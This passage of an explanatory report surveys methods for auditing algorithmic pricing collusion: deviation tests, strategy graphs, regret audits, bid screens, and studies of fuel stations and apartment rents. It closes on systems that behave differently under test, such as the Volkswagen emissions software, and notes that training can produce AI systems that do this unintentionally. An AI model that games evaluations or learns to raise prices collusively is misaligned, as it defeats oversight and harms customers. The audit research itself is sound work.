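The cut raises the cheater's profit from 0.322 to 0.354 for one period. If both sellers then charge 1.54, each earns 0.25, so one period of the price war costs the cheater more than twice what it gained from the cut. Calvano and colleagues found that cheating lost money in more than 95% of cases and typically cost the cheater 3 to 4% of its total discounted profit. They concluded that the sellers had learned to collude by trial and error.

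Calvano and colleagues also considered whether prices were simply returning to a resting point after being disturbed. When they forced only a small price cut, both sellers then charged less than the forced price before prices recovered. The researchers argued that this makes sense as a punishment but would be odd if prices were merely settling back.

### Punishing a rival for raising its price

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price wars follow price increases as well as price cuts. A seller that wants to keep prices high has no obvious reason to punish a rival for charging more. Some sellers in the study even settled on outcomes worse than the competitive one and punished departures from those outcomes.

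Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated this test in an audit of 1,024 frozen pairs. After a forced cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs. After a forced rise to the monopoly price, the rival lowered its price in 960 pairs, to about 1.51 on average, and prices then recovered in the same way.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, had already replied to an early version of Epivent and Lambin's finding by pointing out that a well-known collusive strategy, the grim trigger, also punishes price rises. It charges the competitive price forever after any departure from the agreed one. They still called it "puzzling" that programs learn to do this by trial and error. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that punishing price rises does not rule out collusion, so this test cannot determine whether the programs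 are colluding.

They next traced how prices evolve from all 225 possible starting points, which can be done because each pair of prices determines the next once both policies are frozen. In 914 of the 1,024 policy pairs, every starting point led to the same final price pair or repeating cycle. Prices in those cases will recover after any disturbance, so the recovery is weak evidence that the sellers are enforcing anything. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled the Q-tables with random numbers, prices still returned to where they had been in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained pairs, though the random pairs took almost three times as long.

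Calvano and colleagues had reported much the same in 2020. In 92% of their sessions, prices returned to their usual level from every starting point. The researchers took this as evidence that the sellers had learned to resume cooperation after a punishment. The two groups therefore agree about what the policies do. Convergence on the same prices explains why prices recover, but not why they fall first.

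Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested each seller against a grim-trigger strategy that began by cooperating. Within four periods, 77% of the sellers undercut it and set off a permanent price war. This shows that most of them could not recognize a punishing strategy they had never trained against, but it is weaker evidence about how they behave toward the partner they trained with.

### A better way to cheat

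After the forced cut, the deviation test returns control to the cheater's own policy, which may then choose poor prices and make cheating look less profitable than it could be. Take the earlier example of two shops that each earn 36 per period by charging 6. Suppose one shop's software responds to a cut by charging 4 for one period and then returns to 6. The other shop cuts its price to 4.50 and earns 40.50 in the first period. If its own policy then charges 5 against the rival's 4, it earns 30, for a total of 70.50. It would have earned 72 by leaving its price alone, so cheating appears not to pay. But if it charges 4 in the second period, it earns 32, for a total of 72.50, so a shop that plans both steps does profit from cheating.

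An auditor can look for the best such plan. The rival is frozen, so its price in every situation is fixed, and a computer can solve for the most the cheater could earn from each situation s:

V(s) = highest value, over all prices a, of [ profit from charging a + 0.95 × V(next situation) ]

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this for all 2,048 sellers. The standard one-period undercut lost money in 92% of pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found. On average, it gained 0.035 immediately and lost 0.208 afterward. But the best plan raised profits by 17.5% on average, and at least one seller could gain in all but one of the 1,024 pairs. The researchers had trained these pairs for a fixed time, so they also trained five pairs until the pairs met Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule. In those five, the best plan still raised profits by 10.4%.

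This seems to conflict with the 2020 paper, which reported that in about half of the sessions neither seller could do better at its usual prices and that sellers gave up only 0.2% of their profit on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret that calculation as letting a seller change one price and then return to its old policy. If so, both results can be true, as in the example of the two shops.

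In *Artificial Collusion* (2026), Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel question whether Q-learning sellers collude in a way that matters in practice. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the three also showed that non-collusive policies can pass the usual deviation test, and that a full test would have to check every possible deviation. They did this for a market with two prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* describes an approach that requires no knowledge of the market. It freezes one seller while the other keeps learning, and the learner finds a way to exploit its rival that is more complicated than a single price cut.

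The sellers' high prices therefore seem to persist partly because price cuts are punished and partly because the sellers stop experimenting before they find a more profitable strategy. A seller that briefly cuts its price loses money, which gives it reason to raise the price again. Customers pay the same prices whatever the cause, but an auditor who has tested only one kind of cheating should not report that cheating is never profitable.

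### Introducing the sellers to strangers

Rematching tests whether a program would keep prices high against a rival it did not train with, by pairing frozen sellers from different training runs. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso formed 2,000 such pairs, the index on prices fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell just as far when the rematched sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so the drop occurred because each seller had learned how to respond to one particular partner, not because their usual prices differed.

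Nicolas Eschenbaum and colleagues had found the same collapse in 2022, using 20 prices. But when each seller could remember only its own last price, prices stayed high after the change of partner. An auditor therefore cannot assume that collusion will always collapse when programs are given new partners.

Calvano and colleagues also paired their sellers with new rivals, but let them keep learning. The profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Separating two programs might therefore lower prices only temporarily. The recovery took tens of thousands of periods, which would be years if sellers changed prices hourly but only days if they changed them every ten seconds.

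Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue that these conditions make the risk remote. The rivals have to adopt the same algorithm with the same settings at the same time, even though another pricing rule would earn them more, and learning takes too long to be useful to a company. They suggest that sellers would need an explicit agreement to coordinate this.

Newer algorithms can reach collusive prices faster, which weakens the objection about time. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) simulated sellers with neural networks that can choose any price in a range and use each sale to learn about similar prices. They could reach collusive prices in about 50,000 periods, compared with about a million for Q-learning. In 36% of simulations, punishments made a one-period deviation unprofitable. In the rest, the deviation typically gained only hundredths of a percent. These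 results cover only one-period deviations, so a plan spanning several periods might gain more.

The number of prices the programs can choose from also matters. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the index on prices fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100, but Calvano and colleagues got 0.70 on profits with 100 prices. The different indexes explain only part of the gap, because 0.24 on prices is about 0.37 on profits in this market. The groups also trained their programs differently. An auditor should give the programs the price steps and training schedule that the company uses.

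### Controls for a deviation test

A rival may lower its price after a cut because doing so earns it more today, not to punish the shop that cut first. In the example of the two shops, a shop earns the most today by charging (12 + its rival's price)/4. So if the rival cuts its price by 1, a shop that considers only today's earnings should cut its own by 0.25.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) calculates this baseline for Calvano and colleagues' market. A seller that merely maximizes its current profit cuts its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit that a rival cuts, depending on the prices and the size of the rival's cut. Only a larger response counts as punishment. The Q-learning sellers cut their prices by 1.30 per unit, and the rival that cut first lost money.

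Tran and Yu therefore classify these sellers as punishers, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso say there is no punishment mechanism. Both find that a one-period price cut provokes a strong response and usually loses money. Tran and Yu count any response that exceeds the baseline and makes the cut unprofitable as enforcement, whatever rule produces it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also require the response to make the best available deviation unprofitable, which Tran and Yu did not test. An auditor can avoid the disagreement over terms by reporting that brief cuts usually lose money and that a longer plan would gain 17.5%.

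To isolate a seller's response to a price cut, Tran and Yu clone a running market, including all its future random draws, and force the seller's rival to cut its price in the clone. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the rival is forced down to 1.63. If the other seller then charges 1.63 in the clone but 1.81 in the original, it has matched the full cut, so its response is 1 per unit of price cut. Tran and Yu also compare clones in which nobody cuts, to see how much the copies diverge anyway. Frozen Q-learning sellers don't diverge, but pricing agents built on language models can.

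Tran and Yu tested placebos, programs that cannot collude, in a simulated financial market where traders who know an asset's value can earn more together by holding back their orders. Q-learning traders that valued future profits held back almost as much as a cartel would, which looks like collusion. But the placebos, which valued only current profits and so could not be deterred by future punishment, held back even more. When the researchers forced one of the far-sighted traders to trade more aggressively, its profit rose and its rival did not react. The traders had learned to avoid large orders because random price movements sometimes made those orders look unprofitable.

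Calvano and colleagues made a similar comparison in their 2023 paper, using sellers that had no memory and identical products that cost the sellers 1. When the sellers experimented at random, prices settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. When the researchers replaced random experiments with unrealistically high starting entries in the Q-table, prices stayed much higher, although neither seller could punish the other. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) also finds that sellers that ignore each other's prices can end up near the collusive level if they experiment too little. If a placebo reaches the same prices as the program under test, the auditor should suspect poor learning before collusion.

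Another control is to change the units. Multiplying every cost and price by ten should not change the index if the sellers are responding to the market. Tran and Yu trained a small language model that learned to charge its cost plus 0.5. With a cost of 1, it charged 1.50, and its index, calculated from prices, was 0.06. With a cost of 10, it charged 10.50, far below the competitive price of 14.73, and the index fell to −0.94. The model was following a fixed rule, so the first index had looked competitive only by coincidence.

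Finally, the auditor should check that the test can detect punishment by running it on a program known to punish price cuts. Tran and Yu told one language model to hold the monopoly price and respond to any cut by charging the competitive price for a period. The model lowered its price by 1.72 for each unit of the cut, and the cut lost money, as expected.

They also found two kinds of sellers that could be distinguished only by a deviation test. They trained one language model against a rival that copied its last price, and another against a rival that often undercut it. When each model faced a copy of itself, both charged about twice their cost and earned nearly the same profits. Copies of the first model didn't respond to a 10% price cut, so the cut was profitable, while copies of the second matched it in full and made it unprofitable. This second response occurred in only four of nine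 training runs.

### Drawing a map of the policies

A deviation test requires an estimate of demand, because the auditor has to calculate profits. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) proposes a screen for auditors who can query frozen policies but know nothing about demand. The screen uses a strategy graph, which has a point for every possible situation and an arrow from each situation to the next.

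The simplest example has three prices, low (competitive), middle and high (monopoly), so there are nine price pairs. In a competitive market, both sellers charge the low price whatever happened before, so every pair is followed by low-low. In a collusive market, high-high repeats, and low-low is followed by high-high. The other seven pairs are followed by low-low and then high-high, because a seller that departs from the high price has to go through a punishment before prices recover.

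To find the bottleneck, the auditor counts how many starting price pairs pass through each non-final pair on the way to the final one, including the pair itself. In the competitive market, every starting pair goes directly to low-low, so the highest count is 1. In the collusive market, the seven other non-final pairs all pass through low-low, so its count is 8, including itself.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn tested this and other measures on 1,800 pairs of Q-learning sellers that chose among 15 prices. They varied how heavily the sellers weighted future profits, which produced both competitive and collusive pairs.

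| Measure | Competitive example | Collusive example | Correlation with the index on profits in 1,800 learned pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points that pass through the busiest situation | 1 | 8 | +0.67 |
| Situations that lead directly to the final one, including itself | 9 | 2 | −0.67 |
| Average steps to the final situation | 0.89 | 1.67 | +0.57 |

A correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation in the index unexplained, so the map alone cannot show that a particular pair colludes. The first two measures held up fairly well with a different learning algorithm and when the researchers added rematched pairs, but the correlation for the number of steps fell to 0.18 with rematched pairs. Among the sellers that valued the future most, the most collusive pairs (those with an index above 0.8) had a median score of 223 out of a possible 224 for the busiest situation.

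In one of the nine-pair examples, both sellers settle on the middle price, and after any departure, even a price rise by one seller, both move to the low price. Neither seller could earn more by changing its policy. Punishing a rise is therefore compatible with fully rational collusion, as Calvano and colleagues argued in the dispute over price rises.

The method misses sellers that punish undercutting forever. Suppose high-high leads back to itself, but every other pair leads to low-low and stays there. The map has two separate parts, and the measures use only the larger one, which looks like competition. Yet two sellers that start at the high price will stay there, because undercutting would lead to permanently low prices. Of the 101 equilibria that Eschenbaum and Meylahn analyzed in the three-price market, 28 looked competitive, but 27 of those included a permanent punishment. Q-learning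 rarely produces such policies, but a person could write one. An auditor can catch them by following the arrows from the prices that the sellers charge in the real market.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn describe the map as a way to screen for collusion, not as a finding of it, and they offer no cutoff score. A bottleneck could come from an operating constraint or from arbitrary entries for situations that hardly ever arose in training. The map also grows quickly. Three sellers that choose from 15 prices and remember two periods could face more than 11 million situations.

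### An order for the tests

An auditor with frozen copies of both programs could start with the cheapest test and proceed as follows:

1. **Map the policies.** A strong bottleneck is a reason to continue, but its absence does not clear the sellers. Follow the arrows from the current prices, then estimate demand and compute the index. If the sellers would settle near the competitive price from there and from every other starting point, they are not sustaining high prices.
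2. **Run placebos and change the units.** If a version without memory or concern for the future reaches the same high prices, the likely cause is poor learning. If the index jumps when the currency changes, the program is probably following a fixed rule. The placebo requires permission to retrain the program.
3. **Force price cuts of several sizes and lengths.** Compare the rival's response with the baseline, and run the same test on a known punisher. If the response is no larger than the baseline, or the cuts pay, the rival does not deter them. If it is larger and the cuts lose money, the rival deters simple undercutting.
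4. **Force a price rise.** If the rival responds only to cuts, its policy is more clearly aimed at undercutting. If it responds to rises in the same way, collusion is still possible.
5. **Search for the best deviation.** If an exact calculation finds no profitable plan for either seller, deterrence is complete, which is the strongest evidence of collusion that these tests can give. If it finds one, the high prices also depend on the sellers' failure to discover it. When the policies are too large for an exact calculation, train a challenger against the frozen rival, but remember that a challenger can fail because it learned badly.
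6. **Rematch the sellers with strangers, first with learning off and then with it on.** If prices stay high with learning off, the program could keep them high against rivals it has never met. If they collapse but recover once learning is on, separating the pair will help customers only until the new rivals adapt. If they never recover, separating the pair may be enough.

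## Looking for collusion in market data

An auditor who cannot run a pricing program cannot use a deviation test, and may have only records of past prices and sales. High prices in those records are weak evidence of collusion, because the seller's costs may also be high. But the records may show that the seller repeatedly gave up same-day profit by not charging less. That makes sense for a seller that fears a price war, but not for one that only maximizes its current profit.

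### Measuring what a seller gave up

Suppose a seller with no costs charges 10 on 50 days and sells 4 units a day, and charges 8 on another 50 days and sells 6 units a day. It earns 40 a day at the higher price and 48 at the lower one. If it would also have sold 6 units a day at a price of 8 on the first 50 days, it gave up 8 a day on those days, or an average of 4 a day over all 100 days.

This average is the seller's calibrated regret, which Hartline and colleagues use in their proposed audit of sellers' data. Let σ be a rule that replaces each price p the seller charged with another price σ(p), or leaves it alone. Then:

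calibrated regret = highest value, over all rules σ, of the average of [ profit from charging σ(p) − profit from charging p ]

In the example, the best rule replaces 10 with 8 and leaves 8 unchanged, provided that charging 10 on the cheaper days would not have earned more.

The auditor can apply the rule to each price separately, which allows for what the seller knows about demand. A hotel near offices, for example, may charge more on weekdays because it expects business travelers. The auditor only needs to know whether each price was the best one for the days when the hotel charged it, not why the hotel chose it.

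A simpler measure, best-in-hindsight regret, compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging one price throughout. Hartline and colleagues give an example of a colluding seller that would pass a test based on this measure. Two sellers charge 0.66, but one can recognize customers who won't pay much and charges them 0.30. No single price would have earned that seller more, because it would have earned less from one group or the other. But the seller would have earned more by charging 0.60 instead of 0.66 and keeping the 0.30 price, so its calibrated regret is positive. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that the simpler measure can fail even when neither seller has special knowledge of its customers.

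### Why low regret on all sides rules out collusion

In the earlier example of two shops, a shop that charges the monopoly price of 6 earns 36 that day, but could earn 40.50 by undercutting its rival. Each day at 6 therefore adds 4.50 to its regret. The audit deliberately holds the rival's prices fixed, so a seller cannot justify a high price by arguing that undercutting would start a price war and earn it less in the long run.

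If every seller's calibrated regret approaches zero, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium, in which each price is the seller's best response to its rivals' prices on the days when the seller charged it. It would be the best response even if the market lasted only one day, when threats of later punishment wouldn't work. Collusion in Hartline and colleagues' model depends on such threats, so low regret for every seller rules it out. Prices may still rise and fall together, because all hotels can respond to the same holiday.

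High regret does not prove collusion, because a seller can also have high regret if its software learned badly, as some of the memoryless programs in the sandbox experiments did. Hartline and colleagues accept that such a seller would fail the test, but they argue that good pricing algorithms are easy to obtain, so requiring sellers to use one would do little harm.

### Estimating sales at other prices

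To calculate regret, the auditor must know what the seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. Hartline and colleagues get this information from programs that choose prices partly at random. For each period, the seller must log the probability of each price, the price it charged and the quantity it sold.

Suppose a program charges 10 with probability 90% and 8 with probability 10%. Over 100 days it charges 8 about ten times, selling 6 units each time. The auditor divides each of those ten sales figures by 10%, which gives 60, and counts the other 90 days as zero. The average is 10 × 60 / 100 = 6, which estimates the daily sales the program would have made by always charging 8.

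The auditor then calculates the seller's regret for every plausible cost and keeps the lowest result, which gives the seller the benefit of the doubt. If r is the target level of regret, the seller passes when:

lowest estimated regret + margin of error ≤ 2r

The margin of error is larger when the records are short or the program rarely tries some prices, so a seller cannot pass by revealing too little. The number of periods that guarantees a reliable result is:

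T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × highest price / r)² × (1/π + 1)²

Here k is the number of prices available, α is the accepted chance of error, and π is the lowest probability the program gives any price. The formula assumes at most one sale per period. With ten prices up to $1, a minimum probability of 2%, a target of 5 cents and a 5% chance of error, T is about 1.7 billion periods, which is far more data than a landlord who signs a few hundred leases a year could supply. Fewer periods may be enough in practice, but Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the method is better suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

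The original audit also required the program to give every price some chance of being chosen in every period. Real sellers may refuse, for example because they prefer 2.99 to 3.00. The 2025 version drops this requirement by assuming that prices the seller never tried would have sold as many units as possible. Raising a price should not increase sales, so an untried price can sell at most as much as the next lower price the seller tried. Suppose a seller always charges 8 and sells 6 units. A price of 9 might also have sold 6, earning 54 instead of 48, so the auditor counts 6 of regret. The seller can remove this regret by sometimes charging 9 and showing that it then sells only 5 units, which earns 45. For prices lower than any the seller tried, the auditor assumes that every customer would have bought.

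An auditor who lacks the logged probabilities can estimate them from how often the seller charged each price within a short window. This works only if the program changes its pricing gradually, and Hartline and colleagues do not yet have a test for whether it does.

### When costs are unknown

As in the earlier example of the two shops, a high price can look competitive to a regulator who does not know the seller's costs. The seller that charged 10 and 8 could therefore pass the audit. Suppose the quantity it would sell at a given price is the same every day. If each unit costs 4, the seller makes a profit of 24 a day at either price, so its regret falls from 4 to zero.

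This can happen even when nobody misreports a cost. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learning sellers with true costs of 0.1 and 0.2. In most of 100 runs, the sellers settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but only 0.003 if the auditor assumed a cost of 0.3. With a pass mark of 0.006, the seller would fail if the regulator knew the seller's true cost, but pass if the regulator allowed for costs up to 0.3. The sellers had no memory and could not punish each other, so this experiment shows that the audit can miss high prices, whatever their cause.

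### A seller that passes while prices rise

Auditing only one seller can miss a problem that involves two. Suppose two shops with no costs compete for one customer a day, who will pay up to 10 and buys from the cheaper shop. Prices are whole numbers. The first shop uses a learning program that keeps its calibrated regret low. The second charges 10 on a random 60% of days and 5 on the rest, whatever the first shop does.

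The program could charge 4 and sell every day, earning 4. But if it charges 9, it sells on 60% of days and earns 5.40 on average, so it settles on 9. The second shop sells at 5 on the other days and earns 2 on average. The customer pays 7.40 on average, although the price would fall to 1 if the shops kept undercutting each other.

The second shop ignores its rival, so it cannot be threatening anyone. The first shop has no regret, because 9 is its best response to the second shop's random prices, so an auditor who checked only the first shop would find nothing wrong. The second shop's regret is 6, because always charging 8 against a rival at 9 would have earned it 8 a day instead of 2. But it has no reason to always charge 8, because the program would soon learn to undercut it.

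Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, prove that this kind of outcome is common in their model. It occurs with any no-regret program, as long as the rival earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. Both sellers then receive a substantial share of what a monopolist would earn. The minimum share the paper proves is small, but its calculations suggest that prices can reach at least 74% of the monopoly level. When the program keeps calibrated regret low, the rival can also use a fixed mix of prices at which neither seller could gain by switching algorithms.

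The researchers suggest widening the definition of algorithmic collusion to include strategies without threats. Jason Hartline disagrees in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*. He says that "collusion is a two-way thing" and that each seller must have some way to avoid it. Hartline would ban every pricing algorithm that does not keep calibrated regret low, which would cover the second shop. Aaron Roth, one of the researchers, does not know what regulators should ban. He says that "one way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb," and that this has not historically been illegal.

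The disagreement is partly about whether regulators should prevent threats or high prices. If they care about threats, the second shop has done nothing wrong, but customers still pay far more than the competitive price. In either case, an auditor should try to get records from every seller in the market.

Requiring low calibrated regret would at least limit how far a rival can manipulate a program. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains that a rival facing such a program can do no better than commit to a fixed strategy, as the second shop did. Programs that meet only the best-in-hindsight standard can be manipulated further.

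### Screening bids for contracts

When firms bid for a government contract, the lowest bid usually wins, so an auditor who has all the bids can work out which other bids would have won. In 2022 the economists Sylvain Chassang, Kei Kawai, Jun Nakabayashi and Juan Ortner used this to develop tests for uncompetitive bidding that assume little about costs, and applied them to real auctions. The tests estimate how a firm's profit would change if it raised or lowered all its bids by the same proportion.

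Suppose a firm bids 100 on each of 100 contracts and wins 25. If it could have bid 102 and still won the same 25, it would have earned 50 more regardless of what the work cost. If the gap between its winning bids and the next-lowest bids is too consistent to be luck, the bids don't look competitive under any assumption about costs. A cartel can produce this pattern by having the designated losers bid well above the chosen winner.

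An auditor can infer a range for a firm's costs by considering lower bids it could have made. Suppose the firm won 25 contracts by bidding 100 and would have won 50 by bidding 98. If each contract costs c to carry out, the lower bid would have earned 50 × (98 − c) instead of 25 × (100 − c), which is more whenever c is below 96. The firm's bids therefore make sense only if each contract costs it at least 96. The auditor can judge whether a margin of 4 or less is believable without knowing the exact cost.

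Hartline and colleagues compare these screens with their own regret audit. The screens allow a firm's costs to change between auctions, while the audit assumes a constant cost. But the screens require every bidder's bids and a known rule for choosing the winner, whereas the audit needs only one seller's records. Both methods assume that firms want profit. A firm that bids high because it is already busy may be responding to a real cost that its accounts do not show.

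### Testing whether sellers adopted software together

Some auditors have no sales data but know which sellers use a particular company's pricing software. In *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, Harrington (2024) proposes a way to detect whether competitors agreed to adopt the software. In his model, the software adjusts prices to changes in demand that firms cannot track themselves, so every firm has a legitimate reason to buy it.

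If firms agree to adopt the software together, its developer does best by maximizing their combined profit, as the manager of a cartel would. The more firms join, the fewer outsiders are left to undercut them, so the average price rises. But if each firm decides independently, the developer can charge each firm at most the difference between its profit with the software and its profit without it.

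This difference discourages the developer from raising the average price. Suppose the two-shop example had many shops instead, with each shop's sales depending on its rivals' average price. At the competitive price of 4, each still earns 32. If the software makes half of them charge 5, a shop that adopts it earns 32.50, but a shop that doesn't can charge about 4.13 and earn 34.03. Raising prices helps the shops without the software more than the shops with it, so fewer shops would want to buy it.

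Harrington's formulas give these average prices for the same market:

| Share of shops adopting | Adopters, deciding independently | Adopters, by agreement | Other shops, when adopters have an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.00 | 4.29 | 4.02 |
| 50% | 4.00 | 4.68 | 4.10 |
| 75% | 4.00 | 5.22 | 4.24 |
| 100% | 4.00 | 6.00 | None left |

An auditor can compare adopters' average prices in places or periods with different adoption rates. Prices that rise with adoption are evidence of an agreement. The averages must cover both strong and weak demand, because the software makes prices more sensitive to demand whether or not there is an agreement.

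The comparison can mislead if different kinds of firms adopt at different times. If high-cost firms adopt first, the average price may fall as lower-cost firms join them, which could hide an agreement. If low-cost firms adopt first, the average price may rise even without an agreement. The model also leaves out software that learns by itself to punish undercutting. Such software could raise prices as more firms adopt it, even if each firm chose it independently. Harrington therefore offers the test as circumstantial evidence, to be used alongside other evidence.

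### German fuel stations

Pricing software became widely available to German fuel stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how stations' margins, the gap between the price of fuel and its cost, changed. They did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in signs of algorithmic pricing, such as how often a station changed its price. Most of these changes came around the time the software became widely available, which supports the method.

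Stations that chose the software might have had rising margins without it. To reduce this problem, the researchers used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption at each station. A decision made for a whole brand is less likely to depend on conditions at one station.

Margins rose after adoption only at stations with competitors. A station without competitors could also benefit from software that predicts demand better, but it has nobody to collude with, so the lack of an increase at those stations suggests that the software affected competition. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software.

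Harrington cites this result as proof that the adoption test can work in practice, since adopters charged more when more stations adopted. But the result does not show why they charged more. The supplier may have designed the software to keep prices high, or the programs may have learned to punish undercutting. The inferred adoption dates may also be wrong, because a station can start changing its prices more often for other reasons. A brand's headquarters might also have changed other policies when it bought the software, and the study's estimates could include the effects of those changes.

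### Apartment rents in the United States

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, had better information about who adopted pricing software. They searched archived industry surveys, press releases and social media to learn which apartment managers used it and when. They combined this with yearly rents and occupancy rates from 50 metropolitan areas between 2005 and 2019. By the end, the data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments, about a third of which used the software.

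Two products dominated the market: YieldStar, owned by RealPage, and LRO, which RealPage bought in December 2017. RealPage has since faced lawsuits over its software. The researchers considered two ways it could affect rents. It might help each landlord respond faster to changes in demand, or it might set rents to maximize the combined profit of all its users. These explanations make different predictions:

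| Comparison | Faster response to demand | Coordinated rents |
|---|---|---|
| Users and non-users in a recession | Users have lower rents and fuller buildings | Users have higher rents and emptier buildings |
| Users and non-users in a boom | Users have higher rents and emptier buildings | Same |
| Areas with more users and areas with fewer | Users' rents and occupancy move in the same direction | Users' rents are higher and occupancy is lower |

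The data supported both. From 2008 to 2010, during the recession, landlords who used the software charged lower rents than other landlords and had fewer empty apartments. From 2014 to 2016, they charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. In neighborhoods where more buildings used the same software, users also charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. The number of buildings using the competing software had no significant effect.

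Those neighborhoods might have had higher costs, so Calder-Wang and Kim tested the two explanations more formally in ten cities. They estimated how tenants choose between apartments, then calculated how much rents should exceed costs under each explanation. Subtracting this markup from the rent gives an implied cost. If an explanation is right, its implied costs should be unrelated to factors that do not affect true costs.

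For example, suppose two buildings cost the same to run, but one charges $1,500 and the other, which has more neighbors using the same software, charges $1,525. If separate profit maximization implies a $300 markup at both, their costs would have to be $1,200 and $1,225. If coordination implies markups of $300 and $325, both costs would be $1,200. Coordination fits better because the buildings cost the same to run.

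The test favored coordination among users of each product before the acquisition, but not between users of different products. After the acquisition, the result for the combined company was not statistically significant, possibly because RealPage kept the two products separate. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the rent of each of the roughly 4.2 million apartments nationwide that used the software. That would be about $1.26 billion a year, although the paper gives a total of about $1.5 billion.

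The adoption data seem fairly complete. Calder-Wang and Kim found 2.42 million apartments using the software in the 50 areas in 2019, close to the 2.55 million that RealPage's disclosures imply. But the building records list only the manager in 2019, so they miss earlier changes of manager. The rent data are yearly, so they cannot show how quickly one landlord reacts to another. The formal test compares only two explanations, so it can favor one even if both are wrong. The researchers say they did not detect an act of coordination and cannot explain how coordination would have come about.

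Landlords may instead have benefited from each other's data without coordinating. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, point out that sharing information can change rents even when every landlord maximizes its own profit. They are developing a method to separate rents that better information could explain from rents that landlords could sustain only by punishing each other.

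An article from PYMNTS attributes the small estimate to fixed capacity. A nearly full building has little room for tenants who leave a more expensive rival, so the two hardly compete and would gain little by coordinating.

A White House estimate that also tries to isolate the effect of coordination is much higher. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) put the cost at $70 a month for apartments in buildings that use the software, and at more than $3.8 billion for 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*.

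The two estimates are not independent, because the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024) takes its figures for how tenants respond to rent increases from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study. A building that raises its rent by 1% loses about 4.8% of its tenants if it acts alone, but only 1.9% if all buildings do the same. The Council chose a figure between these two based on the share of apartments that use the software. If a quarter do, the loss is about 4.1%, and the standard formula for the most profitable price gives rents about 5% higher. The Council calculated what coordination would cost, but didn't test whether landlords coordinate.

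The software itself could provide more direct evidence. RealPage says it estimates how sensitive demand is to price, but Calder-Wang and Kim could not determine whether it uses the 4.8% that a single landlord faces or a lower figure for all its users together. An auditor with access to the code and settings could check which figure it uses.

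## Checking whether a system behaves differently under test

A pricing program that passes every test in a sandbox may still overcharge customers in a real shop. Test conditions may differ from real ones, as when engineers test a cooling controller in mild weather and it later faces a heat wave. The system may also keep learning, so results from a frozen policy apply only to that version. Or it may respond to something that occurs only in tests. For example, an ad platform might treat an auditor's new accounts unusually because they have no browsing history.

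A manufacturer can deliberately design software to do better on an official test than in use. Training can also produce this pattern without anyone intending it, if versions that behave differently under test earn more reward or are more likely to survive selection. An auditor can detect both cases the same way, but usually needs documents or testimony to show intent.

### What West Virginia University measured on the road

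Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that turned emissions controls fully on only during official tests. Researchers at West Virginia University found the first evidence by measuring the same cars in a laboratory and on the road, though they were not looking for cheating. *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) recounts that the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, wanted to show European lawmakers that low-emission diesels were feasible. The council paid the university about $69,000 to test three diesels sold in America: a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW.

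*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports the results of fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on set routes in California. The researchers also tested the two Volkswagens in the state's certification laboratory, where cars run on rollers and follow a fixed schedule of speeds. The table gives average emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and respiratory illness, in grams per kilometer. The legal limit was 0.043.

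| Setting | Jetta | Passat | BMW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory certification test | 0.022 | 0.016 | Not tested |
| Highway | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| Los Angeles city streets | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Mountain road | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| San Diego city streets | 1.480 | 0.675 | Not tested |
| San Francisco city streets | Not tested | 0.815 | 0.053 |

Both Volkswagens easily passed the emissions test in the laboratory. On the road, the Jetta's nitrogen oxide emissions averaged 14 to 35 times the limit, and the Passat's averaged 8 to 19 times the limit.

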